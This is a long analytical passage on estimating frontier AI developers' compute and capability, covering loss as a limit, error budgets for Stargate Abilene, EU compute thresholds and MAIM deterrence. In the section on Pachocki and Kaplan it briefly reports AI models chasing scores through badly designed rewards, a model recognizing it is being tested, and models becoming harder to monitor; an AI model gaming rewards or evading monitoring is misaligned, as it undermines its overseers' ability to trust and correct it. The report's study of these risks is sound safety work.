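Later data made the acceleration more convincing. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted results that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

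A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too few to detect a change. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for RL. Their agreement is good evidence of faster progress on such tasks, but weak evidence about work that is harder to score.

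These trends follow whichever company is ahead, so they hide differences in when each company improved. nostalgebraist's comparison suggested that Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale RL about a year after OpenAI. Anthropic's scores only partly support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored almost 8 points higher than its predecessor with the same loss, so later training was already helping a great deal. On Anthropic's index, its models improved by about 16 points a year from June 2024 to February 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. The newer models also had lower loss, so RL may not explain all of the faster improvement.

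At OpenAI, ability and loss improved at different times. From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose 22 points in 11 months, or 24 a year, while loss barely changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, ability rose about 17 points a year, although loss fell by 0.141. 机器之心 also cites METR's finding that the ECI did not accelerate in 2026 as much as OpenAI's loss did.

### Pachocki and Kaplan on loss as a limit

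Pachocki wants developers to use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their models, and to commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. According to 机器之心's summary, he argues that loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate like an ordinary benchmark. Developers can use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and they can measure it before RL, which may bring risks of its own.

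He also acknowledges four weaknesses that Larsen and colleagues list. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to tests that people can act on, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organization could fairly easily make losses comparable with a shared test set. They worry more about the progress after pretraining, because today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

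Kaplan agrees that loss is useful but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- It ignores RL. A limit between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would stop GPT-4.5, the less able of the two.
- Developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by training partly for a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss. To lower an ability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.
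- It would encourage developers to put more RL on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers intended.

For the third drawback, Kaplan offers results from four models that Anthropic trained in the same period. In automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, with the other two in between. He calls these results preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Four models from one company are also weak evidence for a general rule.

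OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Arguing against Pachocki's position, Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the AI models that do the monitoring to improve too. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: ability after all training, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

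Despite this disagreement, Kaplan considers loss a much better sign of ability than training compute, because training methods have improved so quickly. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single run. An outsider can roughly estimate compute from chips and power, but has to rely on the developer for the loss.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

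Public tests mostly cover released models, and the strongest models may not be among them. 机器之心 gives scores for three unreleased Anthropic models: 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. The November model is 6.9 points ahead of it, which is almost four months of progress at 22 points a year. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic had no ability score for it.

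Independent results can be further behind. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. After its May 2026 update, it still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The best public score is therefore a lower bound on the scores a developer can reach internally. It is a less certain bound on useful ability, because the developer may have tuned the released model to the benchmarks.

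## Combining the errors along the whole chain

Most of the chain is multiplication and division, so an analyst can combine the error factors of the links into a single factor for training compute or effective compute. This takes a few lines of arithmetic, but judging whether the errors are independent is harder.

### Why error factors don't simply multiply

Errors in a product are easiest to handle as logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The errors then add, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If an analyst's figure for power is 20% too high and the figure for utilization is 20% too low, the product is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times the true value, or 4% too low.

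Suppose the errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which statisticians call a lognormal distribution. The spread of the total is then:

> s_total = √(s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)

Each s is the standard deviation of one term's logarithm, which measures the typical size of that term's error. The square of s is the variance, and the variances of independent errors add. Terms in the denominator, such as the power per chip, add variance just as terms in the numerator do.

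Published ranges come with different probabilities, so the analyst first has to convert them. In a bell curve, 80% of values are within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle and 90% are within 1.645. Epoch AI considers its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which means:

> s = log10(1.4) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.114
>
> Error factor at 90% = 10^(1.645 × 0.114) ≈ 1.54

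The error factor for a range is the square root of the ratio of its upper end to its lower end. Epoch AI estimates with 80% probability that GPT-4.5's training took 90 to 165 days, which is a factor of 1.35 above or below 122 days.

A first estimate of the error in training compute could combine these two ranges, for power and the length of the run, with three 90% ranges: a factor of 1.5 either way for the chips, a factor of 3 either way for the share of chips, and the usual 30–50% for utilization. In base-10 logarithms, the standard deviations are 0.114 for power, 0.107 for chips, 0.290 for the share, 0.103 for the length of the run and 0.067 for utilization. Added in quadrature, they give 0.352, which corresponds to a 90% range of a factor of 3.8 either way.

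Multiplying the five 90% factors would give about 13, which is much too wide if the errors are independent. Each term has a 5% chance of exceeding the top of its range, so the chance that all five do so is about one in three million.

The share of chips accounts for 68% of the variance in this budget. Its standard deviation is only about 2.5 times that of power, but variance is the square of standard deviation, so its variance is more than six times as large.

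### A budget for Stargate Abilene

Abilene has better public evidence than most sites, so it is a favorable case. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.019 million H100e, which is about 400,000 chips with a combined peak speed of 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Suppose OpenAI pretrains one large model on a third of the finished site for 150 days, at 12.5% of the 8-bit peak:

> 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s × 1/3 × 0.125 × 150 days × 86,400 s ≈ 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP

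The third is a judgment. The earlier central value of 20% applied to a developer's whole fleet, and a large run would normally use a bigger share of the site that hosts it. Meta used about a third of its cluster for Behemoth. The 100,000 or more chips that OpenAI reportedly used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra would be at least a quarter of the finished Abilene site.

| Link | Value | Basis | Error factor (90%) | Part of variance |
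|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 MW | Reported for six of eight buildings | 1.54 | 8% |
| Chips and peak speed | 400,000 chips at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | Reported chip type and published specifications | 1.2 | 1% |
| Share of chips | 1/3 | Assumed | 3 | 54% |
| Length of pretraining | 150 days | Assumed | 2 | 21% |
| Utilization | 12.5% of 8-bit peak | Assumed from other developers' reports | 1.8 | 15% |
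| Pretraining compute | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | Calculated | 4.5 | 100% |

The 90% range is 2.4 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP. It is wider than in the first budget because the evidence from 2026 supports wider ranges for run length and utilization. If the chip type were unknown and that link had an error factor of 2, the combined factor would be 5.2.

Only the first two rows describe the site, and they account for about a tenth of the variance. A perfect measurement of Abilene's power would lower the combined factor from 4.5 to 4.2, whereas knowing the exact share of chips would lower it to 2.8.

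### From training compute to effective compute

Two more links lead to effective compute. The first is total training compute, which is 1.1 to 7 times the pretraining compute, depending on how much reinforcement learning (RL) the developer adds. This range can be expressed as about 2.8 times with an error factor of 2.5. The second is algorithmic efficiency, where the error factor is 3.4 if the reference model is three months old, 10 if it is one year old and about 70 if it is two years old. The central estimates below use Anson Ho's guess that algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year and assume that the developer's methods are average.

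| Quantity | Central estimate | Error factor (90%) | Orders of magnitude either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 MW | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Peak speed | 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Pretraining compute | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Total training compute | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Effective compute, 3-month-old reference | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Effective compute, 1-year-old reference | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 18 | 1.3 |
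| Effective compute, 2-year-old reference | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 99 | 2.0 |

With a one-year-old reference model, the error in effective compute is about one order of magnitude larger in each direction than the error in the facility's peak speed. Algorithmic efficiency then accounts for 63% of the variance, the share of chips for 14%, and power and chips together for less than 3%.

Adding a factor of 5 for algorithmic efficiency to the first budget would raise its total from 3.8 to about 8. A factor of 5 is reasonable only if the reference model is well under a year old.

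The central estimate also depends on which study is used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of around 3x a year, which would put Abilene's effective compute at 9 × 10^27 FLOP relative to methods a year old. The top rate in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* would put it twenty times as high, at 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, although that is a catch-up rate.

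### Shared mistakes and known totals

These totals assume that an error in one link says nothing about the errors in the others. If two errors are related, the variance of their sum has an extra term:

> s_total² = s_1² + s_2² + 2 × ρ × s_1 × s_2

The correlation ρ is 0 for unrelated errors, 1 for errors that always move together and −1 for errors that always move in opposite directions. A single mistaken belief can produce a positive correlation. For example, an analyst who thinks a site is training one model, when it is mostly serving customers, will overestimate both the share of chips used for training and the length of the training run.

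If every pair of links in Abilene's pretraining budget had a correlation of 0.2, the combined factor would rise from 4.5 to 6.7. A correlation of 0.5 would make it about 11, and a correlation of 1 would make it 20, which is the product of the five factors.

Researchers usually have to guess these correlations. In its model of Google DeepMind's computing capacity, Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing and its share of Google's other AI computing. It treats Google's stocks of Nvidia chips and of Google's own TPUs as independent, but calls this a simplification. An error in Google's total would push the estimates of both stocks in the same direction, while buying more of one kind of chip might mean buying less of the other.

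Knowing a total has the opposite effect. Suppose a leaked budget shows how much of Abilene's chip-time a run used, to within a factor of 1.5, but not how many chips it used or for how long. A larger share of the chips would then imply a shorter run, so errors in the two estimates would mostly cancel. The combined factor for pretraining compute would fall from 4.5 to about 2.3, even if the share and the length each remained very uncertain.

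Physical limits can serve the same purpose. Epoch AI projected how many models will exceed various compute thresholds and added up the power that all the projected training runs would need in 2030. The total was unreasonably high in two of its three scenarios, so it lowered its assumptions about investment.

### Medians, means and fat tails

The central estimates above are medians, so the true value is as likely to be higher as lower. The mean of a lognormal distribution is larger than its median:

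> Mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, which is 2.3 times s. For Abilene's pretraining compute, σ is 0.91 and the mean is 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 1.5 times the median. When an analyst adds up many sites, the expected total is the sum of the means. Adding medians with this much uncertainty would give a figure about a third too low.

For effective compute, the mean is almost 5 times the median with a one-year-old reference and about 50 times the median with a two-year-old one. A mean that far above the median depends almost entirely on extreme values that nobody has any evidence for, so the median and the range are more useful.

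A lognormal distribution can also make large errors look too rare if the real distribution has "fat tails", meaning that large errors are more common than a bell curve implies. With Epoch AI's error factor for IT power, a lognormal distribution implies that an estimate would be off by a factor of three or more at about one in 35,000 sites. Epoch AI's database has only about a hundred sites, and its first calculation for Fairwater was probably off by more than a factor of three.

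A fat tail in the power estimate adds little to the combined uncertainty, because power contributes so little of the variance. If the power estimates for 5% of sites had an additional threefold error, the combined factor for pretraining compute would rise only from 4.5 to about 4.7.

A bigger danger is that the ranges throughout the budget are too narrow. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated, with 90% confidence, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, based on evidence about GPT-3, two open models from 2022 and Meta's computing infrastructure. That range implies that the final run takes at least 25% of development compute. The later estimates of the final runs' share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai are all below 25%. The two shares are not quite comparable, since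 a company's R&D includes models it never releases, but a range based on a few older projects was evidently a poor guide to these companies.

If every 90% range in Abilene's budget contained the true value only 70% of the time, the 90% factor for pretraining compute would be about 11 instead of 4.5.

### Published simulations

Monte Carlo simulation can handle distributions that don't fit the formula. If the inputs are close to lognormal and the model is mostly a product, the two methods should agree. Epoch AI publishes enough of its DeepMind model to check:

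| Input | 90% range | Error factor | Part of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips that Google owned at the end of 2025 | 4.25–5.85 million H100e | 1.17 | 12% |
| Fraction already running | 55–88% | 1.26 | 25% |
| DeepMind's fraction of those | 32–67% | 1.45 | 63% |

The formula gives a combined factor of 1.59. The simulation gives a range of 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, which is also a factor of 1.59. As at Abilene, the largest part of the variance comes from a company's private decision about how to divide its chips.

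Epoch AI's simulation for OpenAI is less symmetrical. Its median is 1.74 million H100e, and the bottom of the range is a factor of 1.39 below that, while the top is a factor of 1.26 above. A single error factor would not show this difference. One reason for it is the 10% chance that OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 GW includes cooling and other building loads, a possibility that can only lower the estimate.

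A simulation can also show which inputs hardly matter. About half of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 probably came from Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but Epoch AI could not determine the exact fraction. Raising the assumed fraction from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's capacity by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e, so better evidence about the mix of chips would not change the estimate much.

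Cottier and colleagues used lognormal distributions for most inputs in their simulation of training costs. For models trained on GPUs, the most important inputs were the price of a GPU, which they considered accurate within a factor of 2, and the number of chip-hours, within a factor of 3. Combining these two with the formula gives a factor of 3.7. Their simulation, which included all the inputs, gave a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the median.

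The shape of a distribution can matter as much as its ends. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) tested a forecasting model on the years 2020 to 2023. It assumed that each year's largest training run took between 5% and 50% of the compute used for all the models released that year, with all values in that range equally likely. The median is then 27.5%, whereas a lognormal distribution with the same ends would have a median of about 16%. The choice of shape could therefore change the central estimate by a factor of 1.7 without changing the range. Past data are little help in choosing a shape, since the largest run's share was 46% in 2020 (GPT-3) and 15% in 2022 (Google's Minerva).

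A simulation can also exclude shares above 100% and include shares of zero, which a lognormal distribution can't. A lognormal share of chips with a median of one third and an error factor of 3 has a 5% chance of exceeding 100%, so a simulation should cut off the values above that. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a data center with 237 MW of IT power and an estimated 199,000 H100e, and describes DeepMind's use of it as speculative. With the same central assumptions as for Abilene, a run there would use 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining compute. If there is a 50% chance that the site is contributing to a large run, half of the simulated values are zero, and the 90% range goes from zero to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

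### Adding a second route

An estimate from independent evidence can narrow the result. The best way to combine two such estimates is usually to average their logarithms and give each a weight of 1/s², so that the more precise one counts for more. This is inverse-variance weighting, and the combined spread is:

> s_combined = 1 ÷ √(1/s_1² + 1/s_2²)

Epoch AI has two estimates of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The one from disclosed power is 1.74 million H100e, with an error factor of about 1.32, and the one from cloud spending is 1.64 million, with a factor of about 1.45. Combining them, with 64% of the weight on the power estimate, would give 1.70 million with a factor of 1.25, which is only a small gain in precision. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate instead of combining the two, because the spending calculation needs more assumptions.

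Two estimates from the same source give no such gain, although the formula would show one. If four news articles repeat one leaked figure that is accurate within a factor of 2, treating them as independent would cut the calculated error factor to 1.4, even though the articles add no information to the leak. The only figure in gigawatts for Anthropic's capacity in 2025 comes from OpenAI's memo to its investors, so repeating it elsewhere would not make it more reliable.

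Two datasets from the same organization may overlap too. Epoch AI bases its figures for Amazon's chips partly on its own study of Amazon's data centers, so a match between its chip data and its data center estimates for Amazon is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates.

Two methods can share their most uncertain input. Cottier and colleagues estimate training costs once from hardware prices and once from cloud rental prices, but multiply both by the same number of chip-hours. Averaging the two results would not reduce an error in the chip-hours. If both methods are biased in the same direction, the average can also be less accurate than the better estimate alone. Meta's OPT-175B cost a reported $1.98 million to train, while the hardware method gave $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. Their geometric mean is about $1 million, which is further from the reported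 cost than the rental estimate.

New evidence should sometimes replace part of a calculation. If an analyst learns that OpenAI used 100,000 of Abilene's chips to pretrain GPT-6 Astra, the analyst no longer needs to estimate the site's power or the share of its chips used for the run. With the same assumed run length and utilization, the result is about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, with an error factor of 2.5 if the chip count and speed are together accurate within a factor of 1.2. Averaging this with an estimate for the same run that started from the site's power would be wrong, because both would use the same guesses about length and utilization.

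### Where multiplication stops

Pretraining loss can still fit into the same framework. With the scaling exponent of 0.178, an error of a factor of 4.5 in compute becomes a factor of 1.3 in reducible loss. Including the factor of 1.4 for model size, data and the other unknowns in the scaling law raises this to about 1.5. This factor looks small only because loss changes so slowly with compute, and it is equivalent to a factor of about 11 in compute.

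In Ho and colleagues' formula, task ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so an error factor in compute becomes a number of points to add or subtract. At 4.4 ECI points for each tripling of compute, the factor of 18 for effective compute becomes about 12 points either way. With the slopes of the individual Llama families, the error would be between 8 and 14 points either way.

Those ranges assume that the rule connecting compute to ability stays the same, with no break like the one Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss. It is also hard to derive a new rule from the faster growth in ability since 2024. Epoch AI points out that over the same few months, developers used more RL, let models compute for longer when answering and introduced models that write out their reasoning. The trend alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

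Uncertainty about the kind of later training a model received can be larger than the uncertainty from everything before it in the chain. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but are about 18 points apart on the public ECI scale. If an analyst thought a new model was equally likely to have had GPT-4o's kind of later training or o3's, that alone would give the estimate a standard deviation of 9 points. The total error in effective compute has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and some of that already reflects uncertainty about later training.

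Averaging the light-RL and heavy-RL cases would put the central estimate halfway between them, at a level of ability that neither is likely to produce. An analyst could avoid this by giving a separate range of ability for each case, along with its probability. Epoch AI used separate scenarios in its projection of model counts. It expected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 in a conservative scenario, 30 in its median scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and used simulation only for the uncertainty within each.

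## Which questions the combined estimate can answer

Whether an error factor of 4 or 18 matters depends on how far the estimate is from the value that would change the answer, so an estimate based on one data center can be enough to answer one question and almost useless for another.

### How capable a developer's models are

With an error factor of 18 in effective compute, a central estimate of 150 ECI points has a 90% range of roughly 138 to 162. That range is wider than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart. The same error turns an estimated time horizon of two hours into a range from 20 minutes to 12 hours. Testing the model is better when possible, since benchmark results put o3 within a range of about three points. Estimates from data centers are useful mainly for models that outsiders can't test or that don't exist yet.

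It is easier to show that a site is large enough to reproduce an old model. Training GPT-4 took about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the leak. The chips at Huawei's Horinger site could do that much in about 12 days at 12.5% of their 8-bit peak. Even if the assumed speed is ten times too high, the run would take about four months. An observer can therefore be confident that Horinger could supply GPT-4's training compute, but not that anyone there has trained such a model.

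### Whether a model has passed a compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts by default as having "high-impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

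The table assumes an error factor of 4 at 90%, slightly better than the 4.5 for pretraining compute at Abilene.

| Estimate (FLOP) | 90% range (FLOP) | Chance that the true value is above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 to 10^25 | 5% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25 | 79% |
| 4 × 10^25 | 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 95% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | Over 99.99% |

A regulator who acted on an estimate of 2 × 10^25 would be wrong about one time in five. An estimate of 5 × 10^26 would have to be more than 50 times too high for the true figure to be below the 10^25 threshold. The calculated chance of an error that large relies on the tails of a bell curve, but even correcting a tenfold overestimate would leave the figure at 5 × 10^25, still above the threshold.

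Developers can estimate compute near the threshold much more accurately than outsiders can. The EU allows them a 30% margin of error, so a reported 2 × 10^25 means the true figure is at least 1.4 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the compute before the main pretraining run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. An outside estimate is therefore most useful for detecting when a developer has failed to send a required notification.

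Outsiders also have to include the same computation that is counted under the law. The Commission includes the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer throws away. It leaves out failed experiments, the training of reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning) and the training of a larger model used for distillation. If a training run takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating its data takes another 2 × 10^24, the total is 10^25 FLOP, exactly at the threshold.

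### A ceiling on compute, but not on ability

To find out whether a site *could* have passed a threshold, an analyst can replace the guesses about its use with upper limits. For Horinger, suppose one run used every chip for nine months at 45% of the 16-bit peak, the top of the range for utilization:

> 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.225 × 270 days × 86,400 s ≈ 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The factor is 0.225 because the site's speed is given for 8-bit arithmetic. The ceiling on a training run at Horinger doesn't depend on the share of chips that Huawei gives to training, so most of the remaining error comes from the estimate of the site's capacity. At the top of Epoch AI's range for that capacity, the ceiling would be 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so an observer could rule out a run of 10^28 FLOP there but not one of 10^27 FLOP.

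A ceiling is much less useful for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because almost any AI data center visible from space is big enough to reach it. A 10 MW data center, about the smallest identified by satellite so far, has around 10,000 H100e and could reach the threshold in about 47 days at 12.5% of its 8-bit peak.

The ceiling also covers only the computation done at that site. A developer could combine several sites or start from a model someone else had trained, as Cursor did with Composer 2.

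The ceiling also does not limit ability. Horinger's is more than eight times the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Better training methods raise what a developer can achieve with the same chips, and no one knows by how much. The developer can also distill a stronger model, or use other chips to let the finished model reason for longer.

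### Which of two developers is ahead

When an analyst uses the same method to estimate two developers' AI capability, some errors affect both estimates equally and cancel out when the two are compared. Other errors arise separately in each estimate, so the comparison contains both sets.

| Source of error | Does it cancel? |
|---|---|
| Cooling formula and default overheads | Mostly, if the sites have similar equipment |
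| Typical utilization | Partly, because software and model designs differ |
| Average rate of algorithmic progress | Yes, if the models date from the same time |
| Share of chips and length of the run | No |
| Amount of reinforcement learning | No |
| Each developer's distance from average methods | No |

If two estimates of pretraining compute each had an error factor of 4.5 and none of their errors canceled, their ratio would have an error factor of 8.4. Removing all the error in power, chips and utilization would lower that only to 6.3, because most of the error comes from the share of chips and the length of the run. If one developer's estimate was twice the other's, the chance that the developer with the higher estimate had really used more compute would be about 73%.

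Canceling shared errors helps far more with effective compute. With a two-year-old reference model, each developer's estimate has an error factor of about 99, but most of that comes from uncertainty about the average rate of algorithmic progress, which affects both estimates equally. The ratio of the two estimates has an error factor of about 15. That still equals 11 ECI points, or nine months of progress at 14 points a year. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so this method could easily miss a gap of that size.

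A correct ranking of models by training compute can still rank them wrongly by ability. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods. In its rough example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new methods matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using older methods. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon.

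Epoch AI expected this reversal to be temporary. But it found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. With differences that small, an error factor of 4 would make many rankings little better than guesses, even if ability followed compute exactly.

### Whether something has changed

Repeated estimates of one site share most of their errors, so they measure changes in its power more accurately than the power itself. If the errors in two power estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the error factor is about 1.2 for the change between them and 1.54 for the power itself. For example, an analyst who is wrong about the power of each building at Abilene can still see that the number of buildings has doubled.

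Comparing estimates over time can show how a data center has changed only if the method stays the same. Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft's first Fairwater building fell from 1.5 GW to 369 MW because Epoch had misidentified the cooling equipment.

Changes in how companies use a site, such as Anthropic's move into Colossus 1, are harder to see. Changes in capability may be even harder to see. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved during two years of rapid growth in its computing power, then fell sharply in 2026.

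### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds while calling compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They say compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each link is imperfect. They would use a threshold only to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of the model and an assessment of its risks would then determine which safety measures the developer needs.

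Their argument is mostly practical. A developer can calculate its compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A developer that evades the threshold by using less compute with the same methods also gets a weaker model. Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Because this check relies on usage records, a threshold can work even if estimates from satellite images are poor.

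Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give three reasons why compute is becoming a worse proxy:

- A FLOP of one kind of training can add much more ability than a FLOP of another. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after reasoning training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.
- Developers use compute in ways that the totals often omit, including distillation, synthetic data and reward models.
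- Tools and other software improve a finished model without any further training.

The EU's counting rules include the compute used to generate synthetic data but not the compute used to train the model that generates it, which leaves a gap for distillation. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spends 2 × 10^24 generating private training text with it, and trains a small model on that text with 6 × 10^24. The small model's official total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, although it benefited from a model far above it. If the Commission notices such a model, it can still designate the model as one with "systemic risk" on other grounds, which brings the same duties as passing the threshold.

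These objections are strong when compute is used to rank models, but less so when it is used as a filter. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers themselves think compute can help identify models that deserve scrutiny, because they expect frontier abilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on it. But Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining is now out of date. They put later training at about 1% of pretraining compute in most cases and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and reinforcement learning has since grown far beyond those shares.

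People also disagree about where to set the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, as Heim and Koessler point out, while evidence that models just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it.

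Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the level in a US executive order that is no longer in force, would make outside estimates matter more. The best estimates for GPT-4.5 are only 1.6 to 2.6 times that amount. The filter would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

### Deterrence by mutual observation

A mistaken estimate could have much worse consequences if governments used it to decide whether to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project, and states would hold back because they expected this.

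Each state would need a fairly good idea of what the others were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is feasible through satellites, espionage and inspections, and regard compute as the most robust indicator of AI capabilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to build underground easily, and that most AI companies have lax security.

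Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He accepts that states should watch compute, chips and data centers, but thinks new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter just as much. A country that stockpiles chips for ordinary cloud computing might appear to be racing ahead. Rivals might also miss a breakthrough, and Arnold cites senior American officials' surprise at DeepSeek-R1. He expects progress to come in bursts and at many sites, and warns that the spying needed to follow it could escalate tensions.

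To see how often an observer might be wrong, suppose superintelligence becomes an imminent danger at a known level of effective compute, and a state can estimate a rival project's effective compute with an error factor of 10. That is between the factor of 8.5 for a three-month-old reference model and the factor of 18 for a one-year-old one. Suppose also that of 20 rival projects, one is at three times the danger level and the other 19 are at a third of it.

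| Estimate that triggers an alarm | False alarm rate per safe project | Chance of missing the dangerous project | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the danger level | 50% | 6% | 9.5 | 9% |
| The danger level | 22% | 22% | 4.1 | 16% |
| Three times the danger level | 6% | 50% | 1.1 | 31% |

No trigger in the table makes both mistakes rare, and the real errors would probably be larger because nobody knows the danger level. Waiting for more evidence may not be safe either. If compute grew 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 10x, a project at a third of the danger level would reach it in about three and a half months.

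Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race for superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They propose more transparency and verification, including inspections of data centers. The calculation supports this proposal. With an error factor of 2, an alarm set at the danger level would be right 92% of the time and would almost never miss the dangerous project, but states would need inspections or very good spies to reduce the error that far. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals toward agreements on transparency and verification, so the threat would have to come first, while the errors were still large.

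Writers also disagree about what should trigger sabotage. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line for MAIM. They say that in most projections such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise to deter. American generals, for example, have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without specifying how destructive.

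Ambiguity may well deter a government that knows what its own laboratories are doing. It is less helpful to a government that must work out whether a rival has crossed the line before deciding whether to attack. Fully autonomous research is a way of using chips, and a data center running AI researchers could look exactly like one answering customers' questions.
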